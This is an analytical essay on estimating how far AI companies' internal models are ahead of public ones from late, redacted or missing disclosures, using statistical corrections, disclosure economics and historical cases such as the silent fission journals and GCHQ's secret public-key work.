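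METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. The correct count was none out of 15, with one unknown. More seriously, Anthropic rechecked only the answers that implied higher risk, so the follow-up could lower the number of worrying answers but not raise it. METR had no reason to think the company had pressed staff hard to change their answers, though it saw only summaries of those conversations. In addition, the lowest probability staff could choose was "less than 50%", so an estimate of 40% would have looked the same as an estimate of zero.

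METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on evidence from outside the report. METR had found limits to the model's abilities in its own tests, and customers had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research. The evidence from customers would not be available for a model that only Anthropic's staff had used.

The August report covered two such models. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes the better one, Model 2, as probably the best in the world at the time. Anthropic planned to keep it for internal use. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on the company's capability index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. The size of the hidden lead therefore depends on what outsiders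 want to forecast, and the general index may understate it for AI research.

Brinsa noted that the public version also left out Anthropic's private view that AI might have more than doubled the speed of its research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) repeated only the public wording, and a reader who took it literally would have put the chance of a speed-up of more than 2x at zero. If, for illustration, the private estimate was 1.95x with a standard error of 0.2, that chance was about 40%.

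METR's review corrected this, but it came out on November 5, which was 113 days after the July 15 cut-off for the models in the report. At 29 index points a year, Anthropic would have gained another 9 points in that time.

How much a review can correct depends on what the reviewers can see and publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from the company's internal report. They could check the report's reasoning but had little means of finding facts it left out. In its later assessment of Anthropic's speed of progress, METR had much more data but had to leave out most of its key evidence. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least knew how much was missing.

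An audit of several companies over the same period would be especially useful, because forecasters could compare them without adjusting for different dates. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came close. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its assessment of the AI agents they used internally between mid-February and mid-March, but it covered the risk that agents might escape control, not the rate of progress. Audits like these are voluntary, so a company with something to hide can decline. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full evidence on Anthropic and endorses a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper to subpoena it.

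### Adjusting for results that come out late

Epidemiologists often have to estimate the size of an outbreak before all the cases have been reported. Most people who fell ill yesterday are missing from today's figures, so a growing outbreak can seem to be shrinking. The usual correction divides the number of cases reported so far by the share normally reported by that point. If 40% of cases reach the health department within three days, and it has 100 reports of people who fell ill three days ago, the estimate is 100 / 0.4, or 250 cases.

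A forecaster can do the same with AI models if companies eventually disclose when staff first used them. Suppose a company released half of its older models within three months of staff first using them. If the public has seen two models that staff first used three months ago, the company probably has about four such models in total. Until the company discloses the actual dates, the forecaster can move each recent score back by the typical lag before fitting a trend line.

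To estimate the best score inside the company today, the forecaster extends the trend from the newest public model:

estimated score = public score + speed × time since staff first used that model

On the day of a release, that time is the release lag. Suppose five older models had lags of one, two, two, three and seven months, and progress runs at 29 points a year. The median lag of two months adds 4.8 points to the public score, but the correction could be from 2.4 to 17 points. A forecaster should report that range as well as the central estimate.

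For recent models, the observed lag between internal use and release is misleadingly short. Suppose a company releases half its models two months after staff start using them and the other half after eight. Of the models staff started using in the past six months, only those with a two-month lag can have been released, so the average lag seems to be two months when it is really five. Using only sufficiently old models avoids this problem, but the company's release policy may have changed since then.

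If the lag has grown from two months to six, the correction adds 4.8 points when it should add 14.5. Forecasters can't see the change in the public record until the late models appear. Lags are especially likely to grow when a model is unusually capable, because its developer has more safety testing to do and more reason to keep the advantage to itself.

Some models are never released. Anthropic meant to keep Model 2 internal, and OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Forecasters can use the lag they observe in released models to predict how many more will come out, but not how many never will. Epidemiologists have the same problem with people who are never tested, and they solve it with separate evidence, such as blood samples from the general population. For AI, audits and risk reports have to provide that evidence.

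### Heckman's correction

In the 1970s the economist James Heckman developed a correction for data that are missing because of their own values. A standard example is women's wages, which economists can observe only for women who have jobs. If women with low potential wages are more likely to stay at home, the average observed wage is higher than the average wage all women could earn.

The method first models the chance that each result becomes visible, then uses that chance to correct the average. In the simplest case, with normally distributed results,

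average visible result = μ + kλ

Here μ is the average of all results, visible or not. The number λ depends only on the share of results that are visible. It is 0.20 if 90% are visible, 0.80 if half are, and 1.75 if a tenth are. The number k measures how strongly a result affects its own chance of becoming visible. It is positive when good results are more likely to become visible, and negative when companies keep the best ones secret.

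One visible average can't determine both μ and k, so the method needs a variable that affects the chance of publication but not the result. Economists estimating women's wages have used the number of young children a woman has, assuming that it affects whether she takes a job but not the wage an employer would offer her.

Suppose two research teams do equally good work, but one team's manager lets it publish 90% of its results and the other's stricter manager allows only 50%. The first team's published methods improve a benchmark score by 2.4 points on average and the second's by 3.6. λ is 0.20 for the first team and 0.80 for the second, so k is 1.2 / 0.6 = 2, and the true average gain, μ, is about 2.4 − 2 × 0.20 = 2.0 points. If the published averages were 1.6 and 0.4 instead, μ would again be 2, but k would be −2, because the teams were hiding their best results. Unlike trim and fill, the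 method doesn't assume in advance which results are missing.

It is hard to find a suitable variable for AI companies, because most things that affect publication also depend on the results. DeepMind's embargo applied to papers it considered strategic, and the US government restricted models because of what they could do. The rules that limit promotional statements around a share sale apply whatever the research shows, but the timing of the sale may depend on the results, because a company may choose to sell shares when its research is going well.

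The method also requires knowing what share of results is visible, so it can't replace a register. If a regulator required companies to publish one in ten of their registered results, chosen at random, outsiders would have an ideal variable for Heckman's correction, but they would hardly need the correction because the average of a random sample is already an unbiased estimate.

### What can be said without assumptions

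When nobody knows why results are missing, a forecaster can still calculate bounds, an approach that the economist Charles Manski developed. Suppose 18 of 20 known attempts to scale up a training method worked, and another 30 attempts are unreported. The success rate across all 50 attempts is then at least 36% (18 of 50, if all 30 failed) and at most 96% (48 of 50, if all 30 worked). The published rate of 90% is near the top of this range.

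The distance between the bounds always equals the share of results missing, here 60 percentage points. Publishing more papers narrows the range only if it reduces that share. If an auditor examined 15 of the 30 unreported attempts and found that nine had worked, the bounds would move to 54% and 84%, half as far apart.

An assumption about the direction of the selection narrows the range further.

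| Assumption about the 30 unreported attempts | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 96% |
| They worked no more often than the published ones | 36% | 90% |
| They worked at least as often as the published ones | 90% | 96% |

The second row suits academic teams that drop their failures, and the third suits a company that keeps its successes secret. Someone who doesn't know which of these filters is stronger has to use the first row. If the number of unreported attempts is also uncertain and could be anywhere from 10 to 100, the bounds widen to 15% and 98%.

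Bounds work less well for the best capability reached. The best verified score is a firm lower bound, but an index has no maximum, so an upper bound requires an assumption about how far ahead internal models could be. That assumption also puts bounds on the rate of progress. Suppose the best public score rose by 15 points in a year, and internal models were between 0 and 10 points ahead at both the start and the end. The true rise was then between 5 and 25 points. If an audit later showed that internal models had been exactly 5 points ahead at the start, the range would narrow to between 10 and 20 points.

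### Chips, spending and securities filings

Companies can hide results more easily than data centres. Analysts estimate how many chips a company has from sales figures, power contracts and satellite images, and this limits how much training it could have done:

training compute ≤ number of chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × time

A site with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of capacity, can perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take more than nine months there. If outsiders know the chips arrived six months ago, they can rule out that the site has completed such a run.

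Chip counts can also limit how many attempts the denominator could include. The same site has room for only four full-size 90-day runs a year, so if the company has reported three, it can be hiding at most one of that size. In the scale-up example, a forecaster might have arrived at 30 unreported attempts by calculating that the company had enough chips for 50. This works only for large runs, because a company can fit thousands of small experiments into the same capacity.

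Chips are a much weaker guide to capability, since better methods can get more from the same computing power. They can still help separate progress due to more compute from progress due to better methods. If a new model performs as well as the old methods would have with ten times the compute, and the company can't have used more than four times as much, its methods must have become at least 2.5 times as efficient. Spending figures allow a similar but less precise calculation, because a company's computing bill usually covers both training and serving customers.

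Securities filings can narrow estimates of the current speed of AI progress. Anthropic's filing said the company "may imminently meet" a certain threshold. Cotra explains that this threshold requires progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic can meet it by either observing or expecting that speed, so the filing is compatible with a current speed-up of 1.8 or 2.2 times. A speed-up of 1.2 times would be hard to reconcile with the filing unless Anthropic expected a sudden jump.

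## What can be inferred from silence

Audits and securities filings cover only a few companies, and only some of the time, so a forecaster can often observe only that a company has announced nothing. Some people infer that the company has nothing to announce, while others suspect that it is hiding something. Which reading is better depends on how likely the company would be to stay silent in each case.

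### How much silence should change an estimate

Silence is evidence only as far as it is more probable under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a company has built a model with some new capability, and that a company without one would certainly say nothing. If a company that had succeeded would keep quiet half the time, the forecaster's estimate after hearing nothing should be

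(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.18

| Chance that a successful company keeps quiet | Estimate after silence (30% before) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 28% |
| 100% | 30% |

The likelihood ratio here is the chance in the first column, because a company without the capability is certain to be silent. The ratio can't exceed 1, so silence can lower the estimate or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. Silence can raise the estimate if companies without the capability sometimes speak. Suppose a fifth of them would say publicly that they don't have it yet, and nine in ten companies that do have it would stay silent. The ratio is then 0.9 / 0.8, and silence raises the estimate from 30% to about 33%.

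Waiting longer provides only limited evidence that a company has not succeeded. Suppose half of all successful companies would keep the result secret for good, and the other half would have a 10% chance of announcing it each month. After a year of silence, the estimated chance that a company has succeeded falls from 30% to 22%. After ten years it is 18%, and it stays there because further silence can't rule out a success that the company would never announce.

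Silence from several companies is also weak evidence that none of them has a capability. If each of five companies independently has a 10% chance of having it, the chance that at least one does is 41%. If a company that has it would stay silent 90% of the time, silence from all five lowers that chance only to 38%.

The philosopher Elliott Sober used likelihood ratios in a 2009 paper to assess the slogan that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence. In one of his examples, intermediate forms must once have existed if two species share an ancestor and evolved gradually, but may or may not have existed if the species arose separately. Failing to find an intermediate fossil is therefore evidence against a shared ancestor, but it is very weak because few animals become fossils and people find few of those.

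Suppose, for illustration, that an intermediate form certainly existed if the species share an ancestor, and had a 50% chance of existing if they arose separately. If researchers have a 1% chance of finding a form that existed, their chance of finding nothing is 99% with a shared ancestor and 99.5% without, a ratio of 0.995. Their chance of finding one is 1% with a shared ancestor and 0.5% without, a ratio of 2. The slogan is therefore strictly false, but close to true whenever a search was unlikely to succeed.

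Sober also discusses an old example in which a net can hold only fish longer than ten inches, so a catch of only long fish is no evidence about whether the lake contains short ones. Similarly, if companies keep every model above a certain capability level internal, the public record will contain no such models whether or not they exist.

Some philosophers doubt that probabilities capture how scientists use missing evidence. Brewer points out in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence* that geologists who study the distant past often appeal to missing evidence even though they had little chance of finding any. Brewer thinks they are justified because a gap gives them a starting point for investigating related hypotheses. This seems compatible with Sober's approach, since weak evidence can still be a good reason to look further. A forecaster who lowers an estimate from 30% to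 28% because a company has gone quiet gains almost nothing from the revision, but might learn a lot by finding out why the company went quiet.

### When silence is bad news

Economists have described markets in which silence is far more informative. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that if sellers know how good their product is and can prove it at no cost, buyers should assume the worst about any seller who offers no proof.

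Suppose a product's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and buyers pay a silent seller the average value of all silent sellers' products. If nobody offered proof, buyers would pay 50, so every seller whose product is worth more than 50 would gain by proving it. The remaining products would be worth 25 on average, so sellers whose products are worth more than 25 would then gain by proving it too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by offering proof.

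The unravelling argument applies fairly well to benchmark scores for released models. Anyone can run the test, publishing a score takes the developer almost no effort, and readers know the developer could have measured it. If a company leaves out a well-known benchmark that all its rivals report, readers should suspect its model did badly.

The argument breaks down if buyers aren't sure that a seller has any proof to offer. The accounting researcher Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that sellers with bad news can then hide among sellers with no news. A seller who has proof will show it only if it is better than what buyers assume about silent sellers, and what buyers assume depends on who stays silent. If p is the chance that a seller has proof, and quality is again evenly spread from 0 to 100, these balance when

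value of a silent seller = 100 × √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

| Chance that a seller has proof | Value buyers should put on a silent seller |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50 |
| 50% | 41 |
| 90% | 24 |
| 99% | 9 |
| 100% | 0 |

Even when buyers are 90% sure that a seller has proof, they should value a silent one at 24 rather than zero.

Robert Verrecchia, another accounting researcher, had shown in 1983 that a cost of disclosure has a similar effect. If proving quality costs every seller 10 points, sellers whose quality is below 20 stay silent, and buyers value them at 10, their average quality.

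### Why the best companies might keep quiet

In both of these models the silent sellers are the bad ones. AI companies may be different, because the better a result is, the more a rival can gain from learning about it. Suppose that in the same market sellers with a quality of up to 80 lose nothing by offering proof, but those above 80 lose the equivalent of 60 points because competitors copy them. Sellers between 43 and 80 offer proof and everyone else stays silent, which makes the average silent seller worth about 43. Sellers above 80 stay silent because even the best of them would be left with only 40 after offering proof.

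In this example, a buyer who hears nothing should lower their estimate of the seller's average quality, but raise the probability that the seller is in the top fifth of the market from 20% to about 32%.

Claims about internal models are also hard to verify. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but outsiders have to trust a benchmark score for a model they can't run. Results in cryptography vary in how easy they are to check. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, outsiders can easily check a complete attack that runs in a few hours, because the discoverers can send them the code. A method that only speeds up an impractical attack is much harder to check. A computer-checked proof helps, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem matches the claimed result.

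Outsiders seldom know whether a company has a result to disclose. A customer can be sure that a car maker knows its car's fuel consumption, but a forecaster often can't tell whether an AI company has even started the training run in question. Dye described this situation, in which p, the probability that the company has a result, is well below 100%.

Companies also don't always want to look as capable as possible. Anthropic's safety policy gave it a reason not to report that AI had doubled its speed of research. Boasting can also backfire when the audience already has some information about the person with good news (Harbaugh and To, 2005). Among people who have the news, the weakest gain most from sharing it, so sharing it can make someone look weak. A professor at a famous university may gain nothing by using the title "Doctor" on a voicemail greeting, and a leading AI company may not bother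 to advertise a result that a smaller rival would announce at once.

A stock market listing puts only limited pressure on a company to disclose. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie v. Moab* that leaving something out breaks the main rule against securities fraud only if the omission makes something the company did say misleading. The law is stricter about the documents a company files when it first sells shares, so silence on a topic is more informative there than in a later press release.

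### Redactions, refusals and reports that stop

So far, "silence" has meant that a company publishes nothing and nobody asks. A company can also be silent by blacking out part of a report, declining to answer a question, or stopping publication of something it used to publish regularly. The table uses invented but plausible probabilities to show how each of these might change an estimate of 30%.

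| What outsiders observe | Chance if the company has the capability | Chance if it doesn't | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No announcement | 90% | 100% | 28% |
| "No comment" from a company that often denies false rumours | 90% | 50% | 44% |
| A redacted passage about this capability | 60% | 30% | 46% |
| The end of a regular series of papers on the subject | 30% | 10% | 56% |

A refusal to comment is informative only if the company would have answered differently had the rumour been false. Intelligence agencies neither confirm nor deny reports about their work, even false ones, so that a refusal reveals nothing. An AI company that did the same consistently would leave the estimate at 30%. If it denies some rumours and declines to comment on others, reporters can infer a good deal from which ones it doesn't deny.

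An acknowledged redaction proves that the company has something to withhold, which plain silence doesn't, but it may not show which conclusion the hidden evidence supports. Readers of METR's assessment of Anthropic knew that most of the key evidence was missing, but much of that evidence was ambiguous even to METR. A company may also redact a failure, because competitors could learn from it which approach to avoid. Readers can therefore be more confident that the company has studied the capability than that it has achieved it.

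When a company stops publishing a regular series, forecasters can use its past publication rate as a baseline. They also need to check how much else it stopped publishing at the same time. OpenAI's technical report for GPT-4, released in March 2023, left out the model's size, training compute and training method, all of which the company had described at length for GPT-3. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. Because so many details disappeared together, the change was good evidence of a new policy but poor evidence about any particular method. If a company stops publishing on only one subject, a discovery in that subject becomes a more likely explanation. Companies far from the frontier also start withholding details, as AI21 did when it stopped disclosing its training compute.

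### The missing fission papers

The best-known successful inference from silence concerns the atomic bomb. In April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin after noticing that recent physics journals from the United States, Britain and Germany contained nothing about nuclear fission. Pais (1990) recounts in *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs* that Flyorov correctly concluded that scientists in those countries were working on something in secret, and urged Stalin to look into a uranium bomb.

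The series of papers on fission ended unusually abruptly. Physicists had discovered fission in December 1938, and laboratories in several countries rushed to publish on it in 1939. If they had still been free to publish and interested in the subject, they would very likely have published something.

The silence began as a voluntary effort by physicists. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, traces it to Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York who feared that Germany would build a bomb. In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, suggesting that they might need to keep some results secret and promising to send a cable if American colleagues agreed on anything. When weeks passed without a cable, the French physicists assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and published their finding that fission releases neutrons. Szilard had been trying to win over his colleagues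 the whole time, but his group's cable didn't go out until the end of March, after the French paper had appeared.

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission. American physicists followed in mid-1940, when Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him sensitive papers before printing them. The government took no part in this. Most of the withheld American papers came out only after the war, when the editor of *Physical Review* sent them for publication in March 1946 (APS News, 2024).

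Flyorov was right to infer secrecy, but the countries keeping their work secret had very different projects. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview*, the historian explains that Britain decided to build a bomb in late summer 1941 and the United States went ahead too, but Germany essentially decided not to. Anyone who concluded from the missing papers that all three countries were building bombs would have been wrong about Germany.

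Soviet physicists had also stopped publishing on fission, but this was because Germany's invasion in June 1941 had largely halted their research. Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, for example, had calculated that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of uranium, but because of the invasion they never published the result. A foreign reader who applied Flyorov's reasoning to Soviet journals that winter would have suspected a secret bomb project more than half a year before Stalin ordered one.

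Observers couldn't have dated the bomb project from the missing papers either. American physicists began withholding their work in mid-1940, but Roosevelt did not approve a serious look at the bomb until October 1941. Observers also couldn't tell what the missing papers contained. Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for use in a reactor, but they kept the measurement secret. German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon wouldn't work, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of.

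Flyorov may not have needed to infer the censorship. TIME reported that two national scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications, and that *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one. The censorship covered anything of even indirect military value, so papers on other subjects were disappearing too, which makes the absence of fission papers a little less informative.

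It isn't clear how much Flyorov's letter mattered. Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet bomb, thought it might have played some role in Stalin's decision. But a spy had already sent Moscow a British report in October 1941 showing that a bomb was feasible. Nobody acted on it, according to Holloway partly because the German army was approaching Moscow and partly because the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trap. Stalin gave his order in September 1942, after receiving separate information about German work on the bomb. Since the Soviet leadership hadn't acted on a detailed report from a spy, it probably wouldn't have acted on a gap in some journals alone.

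### Secret cryptography in Britain

Three mathematicians at the British intelligence agency GCHQ invented what is now called public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first exchanging a secret key. James Ellis worked out in 1970 that it was possible. Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another soon afterwards. The American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea independently in 1976, and others published a method equivalent to Cocks's in 1977. The US government biography *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* notes that GCHQ made no official disclosure until 1997.

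Outsiders could not infer GCHQ's discovery of non-secret encryption from its silence, because the agency would have been just as silent if it had discovered nothing. Ellis explains in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that most scientists want to publish first, but cryptography is worth most to its inventors when potential adversaries know as little as possible. The likelihood ratio was therefore about 1, and the silence gave an outsider in 1975 no reason to revise their estimate in either direction.

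Public-key cryptography was first published in 1976, but GCHQ had the idea six years earlier and a working method about three years earlier. Outsiders mistook the first publication for the first discovery until GCHQ opened its files. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that the agency released the first of six papers, written between 1970 and 1987, and that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention. The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography* reports that GCHQ later published two of Ellis's original papers from 1970.

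A single indirect remark was far stronger evidence than two decades of silence. Diffie had heard about Ellis from an acquaintance at the US National Security Agency (NSA) and went to see him years before the disclosure. Ellis couldn't discuss his work, but he remarked that Diffie's side had done more with it than GCHQ had.

Ellis's remark was also fair. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, writes that the British had not thought of digital signatures, one of the most important uses of public-key cryptography. GCHQ's secret lead in one discovery didn't put it ahead in everything that followed from it. Schneier adds that nobody outside knows whether the NSA had the idea before it heard from the British or read about it in the open literature.

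### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. United Nations inspectors returned the next month and by March 2003 had carried out more than 700 inspections without finding stockpiles of either. Many officials in Washington took this as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding them. Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, liked to say that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. After the invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not rebuilt it.

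Failed searches couldn't have been evidence that Iraq had the weapons. If Iraq had none, inspectors were certain to find none, so that result couldn't have been more likely if the weapons existed. Even someone who believed the weapons were perfectly hidden could claim only that the failed searches weren't evidence either way.

The better the inspectors were at finding stockpiles, the more their failed searches should have lowered the estimate. Suppose an analyst was 90% sure that Iraq had stockpiles. If inspectors had a 50% chance of finding them if they existed, the estimate should have fallen only to 82%. If they had a 90% chance, it should have fallen to 47%. So an analyst who began very confident could reasonably have kept most of that confidence for a while, but each further failed search should have reduced it.

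Iraq's government said it had destroyed weapons in secret but couldn't fully document this. A government that still had the weapons couldn't have documented their destruction either, so the missing paperwork was some evidence for stockpiles. It was not strong evidence, because a government that destroys weapons in secret may well keep poor records. The Iraq Survey Group also found that Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to believe that Iraq might still have such weapons. Proving that it had none would have undermined that aim. Unravelling requires that a party with nothing to hide can disclose this without harming itself, so Iraq's silence did not show that it had weapons.

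### Silences that nobody explained

These three cases are famous because someone eventually found out what the silence concealed, so they are a poor guide to how often silence conceals anything. Suppose 100 areas of research go quiet, five because of secret projects and 95 because researchers lost interest or funding. Historians might write about all five secret projects but only two of the other areas. A reader of their books would think that five in seven silences concealed a secret project, when the true figure is one in 20.

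Schneier's question about the NSA may never be answered, so it can't be counted on either side. The list of famous silences also leaves out cases in which people suspected a secret project, found nothing and forgot about it. A forecaster would need a record, begun before the answers were known, of every company or research area that stopped publishing and what later came to light. No such record seems to exist for AI.

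### The supposed stall of late 2024

In November 2024 many people concluded that AI progress was stalling. The Information had reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and at Anthropic, whose Claude 3.5 Opus had not appeared as planned.

The reports were partly right. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it was a smaller advance than people had once expected from the next large model. But in December 2024 the company had announced o3, a reasoning model that scored more than ten times the previous best on FrontierMath. Epoch AI later estimated that the speed of progress had nearly doubled in April 2024, about seven months before the talk of a stall. The delays were evidence that one approach, training ever larger models on more text, was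 yielding smaller gains than companies had hoped, but people mistook this for evidence about progress as a whole.

Suppose a forecaster in October 2024 put the chance of a general stall at 20%. Model delays were likely if there was a stall, say 90%, but also fairly likely if there wasn't, say 50%, because companies were moving staff and chips to reasoning models. Seeing delays should therefore have raised the forecaster's estimate from 20% to 31%. If o3's announcement was ten times as likely without a stall as with one, it should then have lowered the estimate to about 4%.

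Forecasters could not have worked out the cause of Claude 3.5 Opus's delays from the delays alone. The model might have been too weak, too expensive to run, or no longer worth releasing alongside Anthropic's smaller models. Each explanation had different implications for the following year.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Anthropic sometimes publishes what its models discover about encryption. In July 2026, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that Anthropic researchers had found using Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other improved on earlier attacks against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use.

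Anthropic's silence during the autumn was only weak evidence that it had found nothing bigger. It could publish the July results because they put nobody at risk, but it would almost certainly have kept a dangerous weakness quiet. An outsider who had put the chance of a bigger discovery at 30% should therefore have stayed close to that figure. An outsider who expected to hear about half of all serious discoveries would have lowered the estimate too far, to 18% by the end of November.

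On December 2 the NSA and two other federal bodies said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

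Outsiders now know from the statement that internal models can help find new weaknesses in widely used cryptography, and the government's announcement makes that hard to dismiss as marketing. They still can't tell how serious the weaknesses are. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, and the three agencies in effect said the same. But the NSA, in a separate notice on the same day, called the discoveries "a significant threat". Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two assessments, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

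Both descriptions could be accurate. An attack that cut the time needed to break a code from a billion years to a thousand would be a remarkable advance. It would threaten nobody today, but it would give experts good reason to expect worse attacks later. An attack that took a few months on a very large computer would be far more urgent. The published text is consistent with a wide range of attacks between these two.

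The companies also gave no date for the discoveries beyond "in recent months", so a forecaster can't place them precisely on a trend line. They didn't say how much of the work the models did, either. A model that found a weakness from a single prompt would be much more capable than one that helped a team of experts for weeks.

The companies' next steps are more revealing than their omissions. They recommended moving to post-quantum cryptography, whose standards rest on different mathematics, and brought forward their own move from several years away to the first half of 2027. This is expensive, so they probably regard the weaknesses as serious, although the government had also called for a faster move. Their recommendation suggests that the affected systems are among those that post-quantum cryptography is meant to replace. Those include the elliptic-curve methods that Bitcoin uses to prove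 that an owner has authorised a payment.

The statement doesn't mention elliptic curves, and traders seem to have been unsure how to interpret the omission. The Rupture Brief reports that Bitcoin's price rose by about 3% after the statement and lost the gain by mid-afternoon. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that had already unsettled markets.

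The companies could have proved more without revealing their methods. For instance, if the weakness lets them break a particular kind of code, they could have solved a public test problem that nobody else can solve. Outsiders could then have measured the size of the advance, but attackers would also have learned which kind of code has the weakness.

In this case, two companies made discoveries of this kind and said nothing in public until the government had spoken. A rival that has announced nothing may have found nothing, or it may be talking to the same officials, so its silence should barely change estimates of whether it has made a similar discovery.

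### Using silence in a forecast

Silence usually justifies only a small change in a probability, but it can be a good reason to widen a forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks a company's best internal model is about 5 index points ahead of its public one, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The forecaster also sees a 20% chance that the company has recently made a large advance, which would make the lead about 15 points with the same standard deviation. If the company would keep such an advance quiet nine times in ten, its silence lowers that probability only from 20% to 18%.

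| | Ignoring a possible hidden advance | Allowing for one after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Median lead | 5 points | 5.6 points |
| Lead with a 10% chance of being exceeded | 7.6 points | 14.8 points |

The median hardly moves, but the upper end of the range almost doubles, so a forecaster who reported only the median would hide nearly all of the difference.

The figure of 15 points has to come from evidence other than the silence, such as an audit or the size of earlier jumps, because a company that had made a 30-point advance might be just as quiet. A forecaster also can't tell from the silence whether the advance came last week or six months ago, or whether it came from better methods or more chips.
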